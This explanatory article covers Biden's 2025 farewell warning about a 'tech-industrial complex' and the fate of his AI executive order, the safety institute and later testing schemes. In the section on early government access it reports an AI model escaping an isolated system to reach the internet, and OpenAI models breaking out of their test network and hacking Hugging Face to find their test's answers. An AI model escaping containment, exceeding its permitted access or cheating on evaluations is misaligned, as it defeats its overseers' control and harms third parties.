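# Biden's 2025 farewell warning of a "tech-industrial complex" and his AI policy legacy

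## What Biden said in his farewell address

On 15 January 2025, five days before his term ended, President Joe Biden gave a farewell address from the Oval Office. He spoke for about 17 minutes and spent much of that time on warnings. He said that an oligarchy, meaning rule by a few very rich people, was taking shape in the United States. He feared the rise of a "tech-industrial complex", his phrase for a concentration of technology, wealth and power that could endanger the country. He also said that artificial intelligence (AI) could create new threats unless safeguards were in place.

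Biden's own safeguards rested mainly on Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote of Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department to test advanced AI, continued after the order was revoked, but in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People still disagree about whether Biden's safeguards were sound and whether the danger he named is real. Both disputes go back to his farewell address, which spent about a minute on AI.

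### The warning, in Biden's order

Biden began his warning a little over seven minutes into the address, according to the time marks in *Joe Biden's Farewell Address*, a transcript from the company Rev. The Office of the Federal Register's *Farewell Address to the Nation* (2025) shows that he spoke at 8 p.m. and opened with that day's ceasefire deal between Israel and Hamas. He then discussed the Statue of Liberty and the separation of powers, and reviewed his administration's achievements before turning to the warning.

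In the address, printed as *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025), Biden first warned of a dangerous concentration of power among "a very few ultrawealthy people" and said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". He said it threatened democracy, basic rights and everyone's fair shot at getting ahead. He compared the situation to that of more than a century earlier, when the robber barons built monopolies in businesses such as oil and steel. Americans had "busted the trusts", he said, not by punishing the wealthy but by making them play by the same rules as everybody else. He said that the country had to do this again, and then that his administration had spent four years doing so.

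Biden turned next to climate policy, saying that "powerful forces" wanted to use their unchecked influence to undo his climate measures for the sake of power and profit. This is the one place in the address where he describes how the danger works: rich interests gain a hold on government and use it to remove rules that stand in their way. He then said that he saw "the same dangers" in the concentration of technology, power and wealth. He quoted President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 farewell warning about the military-industrial complex and said that, six decades later, he was equally concerned about a tech-industrial one. He did not define the term or name any company or executive, and, as the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) pointed out, he did not name Trump either.

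Biden then spoke mostly about information. He said that Americans were being buried under "an avalanche of misinformation and disinformation", that the free press was crumbling, that editors were disappearing, and that social media was "giving up on fact-checking". He wanted the country to hold social platforms accountable but did not say how. Press versions of the speech differ in small ways. CBS News printed "Errors are disappearing" where the full transcripts have "Editors", which nearly reverses the meaning.

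Biden then spent eight sentences on AI, about 130 of the 2,278 words in the transcript of his *Remarks* (2025). He called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time" and said nothing offered greater possibilities or risks for the economy, security, society and humanity. AI might even help to end cancer as we know it, he said, but without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, way of life, privacy, work and national defence. He said the country had to make sure that AI was safe, trustworthy and good for all humankind. He ended the passage by saying that in the age of AI "the people must govern", and that America, not China, must lead the world in developing it.

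Biden listed what AI might harm but did not say how, so he could have meant surveillance, lost jobs, AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape their makers' control. He also did not say what should happen if safeguards conflicted with staying ahead of China, although much of the argument over AI policy is about that question.

Biden had made part of this argument before. In July 2023, when AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, he argued that social media had already shown the harm a powerful technology can do without the right safeguards (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The farewell address also discusses platforms first and AI second, but its tone towards the industry is different. In 2023 Biden told his audience that they would be critical in guiding innovation responsibly, and the farewell address has no such line.

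Biden had also spoken about AI two days earlier, in a foreign policy speech at the State Department. He asked his successor to carry forward his work on AI and climate, a choice Khalid (2025), in *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list*, found somewhat surprising. He said that AI could reshape economies, governments and entire societies, and that America must stay in the lead and not let the technology move offshore as computer chips had. In that speech he presented AI mainly as a contest between countries, while in the farewell address he made it part of a warning about power at home and mentioned the contest only in the final sentence of the passage on AI.

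### What he left out

After the AI passage Biden left it to the three branches of government, the press and ordinary Americans to confront "these powerful forces". He then listed the reforms he wanted:

- a tax code under which billionaires pay their fair share
- an end to "dark money", the hidden funding behind many campaign contributions
- an 18-year term limit and stronger ethics rules for the Supreme Court
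- a ban on stock trading by members of Congress
- a constitutional amendment making clear that no president is immune from prosecution for crimes committed in office

Axios' *Biden jabs at Trump in farewell address, but pledges peaceful transition* (2025) linked the last of these to the Supreme Court's ruling that presidents have immunity for official acts. That ruling arose from the federal case against Trump over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

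None of the five is an AI law. Biden did not ask Congress to require testing or create a regulator. He mentioned neither the 2023 order nor the AI Safety Institute, though the order was still in force that evening and his words "safe and trustworthy" echo its title. A listener new to the subject could have concluded that the government had no AI safeguards, and would not have learned that the next president could cancel the main one with a signature. Biden's *Letter to the Nation on the Biden-Harris Administration Record* (2025), published the same day, does not mention AI. By contrast, when Biden announced the order in October 2023, he spoke for 997 seconds, according to the figures with his *Remarks* of that day, which is almost as long as the entire farewell.

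A charitable reading of the omission is that if Biden believed money's capture of government is what makes technology policy go wrong, campaign finance and ethics rules had to come before any AI statute, since a captured Congress would not pass a good one. The sequence of the speech supports this, because the reforms follow directly from the "powerful forces". But this reading does not fully explain the omission. Farewell addresses deal in broad themes, yet Biden found room to boast of his climate law, his gun safety law and Medicare's new power to negotiate drug prices. He could have given the AI order a sentence, but either chose not to or did not think of it.

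### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower had been a general before he was president, which gave weight to what he said about the armed forces. He spoke on 17 January 1961, three days before John F. Kennedy succeeded him. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that new threats constantly arise and that he would mention only two, the first of which Biden borrowed from.

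That first warning was about the permanent arms industry. Until the Second World War, Eisenhower said, the country had no armaments industry, and civilian manufacturers made weapons when needed. He accepted that the Cold War had made a permanent industry necessary. By 1961 three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations. Eisenhower feared that the armed forces and their suppliers would together gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", in government. The influence could be unsought because an establishment of that size, with that much public money at stake, could sway policy without anyone plotting to.

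Eisenhower's second warning is less famous. The same technological revolution had made research so expensive that government contracts were replacing intellectual curiosity. He saw a danger that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars, and a reverse danger that a "scientific-technological elite" might gain control of public policy.

Eisenhower's second warning, about the capture of public policy, fits Biden's point better than the one Biden quoted. Biden feared that the people who control a technology would end up steering policy. The trouble with a military-industrial complex comes from a buyer and a seller depending on each other, but Biden described only a seller. He said nothing about government contracts with technology companies, and the social platforms he complained of earn their money from advertisers.

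The parallel with Eisenhower's 1961 address is imperfect because the two presidents warned about elites with different kinds of power. Eisenhower's scientists had influence because of their expertise, and Washington funded much of their work, whereas the billionaires of 2025 had influence through what they owned and could spend their own money on Washington. Biden's proposals on taxes and dark money address ownership but would do little about influence based on expertise. With AI, that may be the harder problem, since officials who want to regulate an advanced model depend heavily on its developer to explain what it can do.

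Biden also used the word "potential" differently from Eisenhower, who treated the military-industrial complex as a fact and applied the word to the "disastrous rise of misplaced power." Biden spoke of the "potential rise" of the complex itself. He was surer about the oligarchy, which he described in the present tense. Biden therefore claimed less about a tech-industrial complex than the phrase's fame suggests, and anyone judging whether he was right first has to decide whether he was describing 2025 or predicting something later.

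The two presidents proposed similar remedies. Eisenhower trusted "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", and Biden trusted the people, who he said must govern. Both also wanted to keep what they warned about, Eisenhower because of the Soviet Union and Biden partly because of China.

### The setting and the first reactions

Biden named nobody, but his audience could guess whom he might have meant. Earlier that month Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and his line about social media was an indirect criticism of that decision. Olorunnipa and Wootson (2025) reported in the Washington Post that technology executives had been visiting Trump and dining with him at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate, and had given millions to his inaugural committee. Elon Musk, the world's richest person and the owner of the social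 platform X, was about to take a role in government. NTD's *Biden Gives Farewell Address, Warns of ‘Tech-Industrial Complex’* described him as the incoming co-commissioner of the proposed Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's project for cutting federal spending. When asked whether Biden had meant Musk, an aide demurred, but said Musk "was certainly an example of one".

Many of the first accounts treated the speech as a comment on the incoming administration and its rich friends, and none of those cited here mentioned AI in the headline. GZERO Media's *Biden’s farewell speech sounds alarm* (2025) called the address ominous and tied it to the influence of billionaires like Musk. Roll Call's *‘Oligarchy is taking shape’* (2025) noted the echo of Eisenhower just below its headline. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Five things to know about Biden's farewell address*, found it striking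 that Biden gave dire warnings and asked for a change to the Constitution instead of simply summing up his term. Olorunnipa and Wootson described a self-proclaimed optimist ending a 50-year career afraid that the richest citizens were eroding the nation's promise.

The sharpest criticism in the early coverage came from the Associated Press report in Fortune, which observed that Biden had done little in office to advance the reforms he was now urging. The criticism is fair, and it conflicts with his claim to have spent four years making the wealthy play by the rules. It weakens his credibility more than the warning itself, which could be accurate whatever he had done about it. The criticism doesn't fully apply to AI, where he had acted, though through an order that his successor could undo.

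Biden does not seem to have returned to the subject in any prominent way since leaving office, though a passing remark would be easy to miss. He has given speeches, including one in the summer of 2025 to a conference of personnel managers in San Diego, where he praised their profession and said that they underestimated their own value, as Casselbury and Mayer reported in *Biden* (2025). Before the November 2026 midterm elections, former president Barack Obama pressed Democrats to campaign on AI, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

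## Executive Order 14110, the US AI Safety Institute and the revocation

The safeguards Biden left out of his farewell address were mostly instructions to federal agencies. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 150 separate requirements in the 2023 order, including measures on visas for AI scientists, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, labels for AI-generated images, and discrimination in housing and hiring. Many only required an official to write a report, publish guidance or "consider" a new rule. In Section 4.2, however, Biden used a national defence law to place a duty on AI companies themselves.

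### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". To fit the definition, a model had to learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without people labelling each example). It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and be useful in a wide range of settings. Finally, it had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would.

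Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Only the third example concerns the model's own behaviour rather than what people might do with it. A model that could help to make a weapon met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

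The legal basis for section 4.2 was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents have mostly used to make factories fill defence orders first. The act also lets the government demand information from companies about what they make, and section 4.2 relied on that power. Biden therefore did not need a new law from Congress, but the reporting requirement would last only as long as the sitting president wanted it.

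Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- any training of such models, under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that a finished model runs on), and how they guarded them
- the model's results in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

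NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself or spread. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

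These were all reporting requirements. A company did not need the government's approval to train or release a model, and did not have to hand the model over for testing. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they ran, but did not require them to run any. It also gave Commerce officials no power to stop a release, even if they found something alarming in a report.

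### The thresholds

The definition depended on what a model could do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. Biden therefore set thresholds based on the amount of computation, to apply until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small model of that kind could be dangerous. The duty also covered computing clusters that were housed in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading type when Biden signed the order.

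A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of that maximum, the same run would take about 29 days. Reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would take about 17 minutes at full speed and 42 minutes at 40%.

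A company could therefore have to report a model but not the cluster that trained it. A cluster half the threshold size, for example, could train a reportable model in about 58 days at 40% use. Officials mainly learned from the cluster rule where a company could train such a model quickly.

### What agencies carried out

On the order's first anniversary, in October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". As part of these actions, developers of the most powerful AI systems had reported their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The government had also hired more than 250 AI specialists and given over 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources.

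In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the company reports quarterly. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, either before Biden left office or since. The reporting scheme therefore operated without a regulation setting a regular schedule.

Researchers at Stanford HAI looked for public evidence that agencies had met the requirements the White House had marked as complete. They could confirm 11 of the 21 that were due within 90 days. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71%.

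Some of the unconfirmed requirements may still have been met, since some of the work, such as a report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction, was never likely to be fully public. But the White House was assessing its own work, and Stanford's published counts stop at 180 days, so the figure of more than a hundred has had less outside checking than the earlier claims. The figure is also a count of tasks, which is little evidence of their effects. One of the 150, for example, was a request for public comments on which occupations were short of workers.

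### The revocation

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens by attacking diversity programmes and Biden's border policy and in which AI was a small part. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a follow-up order that March, puts the number of Biden orders and memoranda cancelled in January at 78. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, Trump told agencies to immediately stop carrying out the revoked orders and gave two White House policy directors 45 days to review what agencies had already done under them.

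Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but people often credit the revocation to a different order he signed three days later. The mistake is understandable, because the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) states near the beginning that "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Further down, however, it refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". NIST's notice of the rescission, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also gives the date as 20 January.

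On 23 January Trump ordered three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that might hinder American "dominance" in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

The review was necessary because revoking an order stops the instruction without undoing everything that followed from it. Guidance that NIST had published stayed published, and a policy that another office had issued under its own authority stayed in force until that office changed it. The main pieces fared as follows:

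| Part of Biden's AI policy | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on models and clusters | Ended | The duty fell with the order |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Ended | No final rule appears to have followed |
| White House AI Council | Ended | The order that created it was gone |
| Rules on agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Rewritten | The budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
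| AI Safety Institute | Survived, then changed | Commerce gave it a new name and remit in June 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | Unclear | Trump ordered a review of all Biden's security memoranda |

The rules on agencies' own AI use came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to appoint a chief AI officer. M-24-18 covered AI purchases. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise both. The replacements, issued in April 2025, put more weight on adopting AI quickly but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The two administrations differed less in this area than the language of the January orders suggests.

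Biden's national security memorandum on AI may still be in force, in whole or in part. He had called for it in the 2023 order and issued it in October 2024 to govern how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Because it was a separate document, revoking the order did not automatically revoke it. Trump told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend which to rescind, but no public decision on the AI memorandum seems to have followed.

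The legal basis for one part of section 4.2 also survived the revocation. In that section, Biden had told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. Trump confirmed in a message to Congress, printed in *House Document 119-28* alongside the order of 20 January, that the emergency "remains in effect". The instruction to Commerce is gone, but a president who wanted such rules could still use the emergency as their legal basis.

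### From safety institute to "super intelligence" centre

The AI Safety Institute outlived the order partly because it had never depended on the order. The 2023 order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI but did not mention the institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in Britain, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit there in November 2023. The national security memorandum, which the White House described as the institute's "formal charter", later made it the government's centre for testing advanced models. Because Congress had not created the institute by law, the next Commerce Secretary was free to reshape it.

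In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. The agreements let government staff test models themselves, whereas under section 4.2 they relied on developers' accounts of their own tests. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results before the end of the year.

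Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed within NIST and continued testing models under voluntary agreements. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still examining safety and vulnerabilities.

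The new remit also gave the centre new work. It was to assess AI systems from rival countries, look for hidden "backdoors" in them, and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its tests of dangerous abilities were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's 2023 order had listed some of the same risks, along with models that evade human control. Lutnick's examples were not a complete list, so the centre could still study that risk, but he did not name it as a priority.

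In autumn 2026 Trump began to promote the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the change as a rebranding led by the president and technology executives. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work in almost the same words as Lutnick's list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

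Its leadership has changed faster than its duties. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director, but he left in less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official who said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

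That report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the centre as tiny. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has still kept adding partners. NIST lists several agreements from around the first half of 2026, including a research partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an arrangement to evaluate AI for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

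Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. This matters more now that the centre has a part in the administration's voluntary scheme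 for testing the most advanced models before release.

It is also unclear how much of the results the public will see. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the models that NIST names in its summaries of the centre's evaluations since the June 2025 renaming all come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so outsiders can learn much more about how the government rates those companies' models than about how it rates American ones.

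## Were Biden's AI safeguards sound?

Defenders of the 2023 order argue that officials cannot judge a dangerous AI model if they first hear of it on the day of its release. Biden wrote in the order that making AI safe required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", and his officials hired specialists and collected companies' test results before any emergency. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, made the same case for preparation in June 2026, when he criticized the Trump administration's improvised restrictions on new models. According to PYMNTS, Khan complained of "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts that you need" and of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

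There is also a case for requiring reports first and setting firmer rules later. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. Making companies disclose what they know is one way to address this dilemma, and Biden tried it about two years before California did.

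In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump wrote in his order of 23 January 2025 that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called Biden's order a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. In 2026, the American Enterprise Institute made a broader free-market case against a later plan to vet models, arguing that standards practitioners develop from experience come more slowly than a licensing regime but are less likely to become a "competitive moat that protects incumbents".

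These objections fit some parts of the 2023 order better than others. The complaint about ideology applies to its provisions on discrimination, not to the company reports required under section 4.2. That section did not require companies to get a license, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that no more than about 15 companies would have to report. If a company had dropped a model to avoid reporting on it, that would be good evidence that the requirement harmed innovation, but opponents do not seem to have found such a case.

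The legal objection is harder to dismiss. The Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence, lets a president gather the information needed to administer it. Opponents said continuous monitoring of a mostly civilian product had little to do with that purpose. Commerce could answer that it had long used the same power to make companies complete surveys about defence-related industries. No company appears to have sued, so no judge ruled on the point.

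Other critics want the government to oversee advanced AI but dislike the tools that presidents have chosen. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, accepts confidential testing of models but wants a published method, accredited outside testers and a civilian agency backed by Congress. She was criticizing Trump's order of June 2026. But such critics can also fault Biden's order for measuring computing power instead of danger and for depending on one president's signature.

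### A threshold below which most Claude models fell

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than the 10^26 operations that triggered reports under section 4.2. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification on X that backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

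If the interim threshold had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, even if their test results were alarming. It might still have had to report Mythos and Fable, the most capable Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that these two used more than 10^26 operations. Officials would also have known about any computing clusters above the separate hardware threshold.

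The order's threshold of 10^26 operations became outdated as developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held for the 37 months from the signing of the order to the end of November 2026, the requirement fell by a factor of 2^(37/8), or about 25. A developer could then match a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 with about 4 × 10^24. The Commerce Department would have had to lower the threshold to that level to keep covering models of the same ability.

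Biden's defenders can reply that he expected this. The 10^26 figure was interim, and he told the Commerce Secretary to regularly update the reporting conditions. But when Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024, it kept 10^26. That was less than a year after Biden set the figure, which may have been too soon for a change, and nobody can know what officials would have done by 2026.

Lowering the threshold could also cause problems by burdening smaller developers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, raised this objection to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. By a rough calculation, an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed would take about seven million hours to perform that many operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes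 to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not.

Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, at least ten times Kaplan's figure for most Claude models. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude had typically been too high. Officials relying on such estimates would struggle to set any threshold well, which is a reason to make companies report the real figures.

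Some researchers have looked for a better trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring the danger itself, but they require a model to test, whereas a company knows its computing budget in advance. The most workable rule would probably use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next.

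Data could settle the dispute over the trigger. This would require a list of recent models, with the computation used for each and their scores on the same tests of hacking and weapons-related ability. If many of the dangerous models fell below 10^26, the interim threshold was a poor guide by 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tillipman, so it could probably supply many of the scores. The companies would have to provide the computing figures, which they rarely publish.

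### Whether government needs to see models early

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026. The company at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. When a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message, it did so and then built a route to the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

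The Trump administration had cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, but it now wanted early access to such models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI test their models. On 2 June, after industry lobbying, Trump signed an order that gave the government less time with the models than the 90 days proposed in an earlier draft.

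| | 2023 order, section 4.2 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Mandatory | Voluntary, with a clause disclaiming any licensing regime |
| What the government receives | Written reports, including developers' own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Models covered | Above a published number of operations | Designated by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), using a classified benchmark |
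| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's June order draws more on Biden's AI Safety Institute than on Biden's order. Press accounts that treated it as a revival of Biden's order were partly right, since both presidents wanted officials to know about dangerous models in time to prepare. But Trump did not restore the reporting duty, and he concentrated on a narrower range of risks. In one respect he went further than section 4.2 of Biden's order, by seeking access to the models themselves, as the institute had done in its voluntary agreements of 2024.

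The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, before officials had written the framework the order called for, Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, presumably because it could not separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough.

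OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to partners vetted by the government. The company objected to making such vetting permanent, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

Critics on both the right and the left called this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only" and said officials had reportedly finalized it in early August but declined to publish it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in October. In early November,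 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Just Security pointed out that the order itself could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing, because Trump invoked no statute that would allow it and Congress had passed no new one. Commerce could achieve much the same result under export-control law. Tillipman expects federal purchasing to be a third route. An agency can favour bidders whose models have been through the government's evaluation, and that preference can later become a condition of sale.

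These events bear out one of the opponents' fears. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue could extract concessions from it. This is a strong argument against letting officials block releases at their own discretion, but a much weaker one against section 4.2, which gave them no power to block releases. Repealing the 2023 order did not protect companies from government control. It did not cause the June restrictions either, since Mythos would have worried any administration.

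An incident in July 2026 gives more support to the defenders' case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service connected to the outside, moved through the company's research network and reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI tools, might hold the answers to their test, and they broke into it. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

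Neither order would have prevented the break-in. At least one of the models was unreleased, so government access that begins 30 days before a release might have come too late. Section 4.2 would arguably have required OpenAI to report the escape if the models were above the threshold, but under Commerce's proposed quarterly schedule, the report could have arrived months later.

The strongest evidence on early access would be a record of how often government testers found a danger that the developer had missed, and what the developer then changed. CAISI's assessments should show this, but officials told the centre in June to stop reporting on them publicly while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. The government could also publish its reasons for acting against Fable, which would show whether earlier reports from Anthropic could have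 led to a calmer decision.

### An order or a statute

The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted just under a year. A statute would have been much harder to cancel, but he had little chance of getting one. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress until 3 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AI a public issue. After that, Republicans held the House, and most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats and their allies had 51.

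Biden probably could not have persuaded Congress to make reporting mandatory, given how strongly Republicans opposed his order, but he might have won a law formally authorising the AI Safety Institute if he had made it a priority. In 2024 a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to do this for the institute or a similar centre. Both had bipartisan support, and dozens of companies and other organisations asked Congress to act before the end of the year, but neither became law. Party leaders have not published the vote counts or negotiations of December 2024, which would show how close the bills came to passing.

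States then passed the kind of law that Congress had not. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. No president can revoke these laws by executive order, although Congress could override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws for years.

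Biden's order influenced the state laws even after its repeal. American bills often use a high compute threshold inspired by it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and California adopted 10^26. To meet opponents' concerns, California legislators excluded models below the threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits and removed the state attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to an analysis for a state Assembly committee. Biden had let Commerce change the number without a vote, but California's legislature has to pass another law to change it, which makes the state's threshold more durable but harder to correct.

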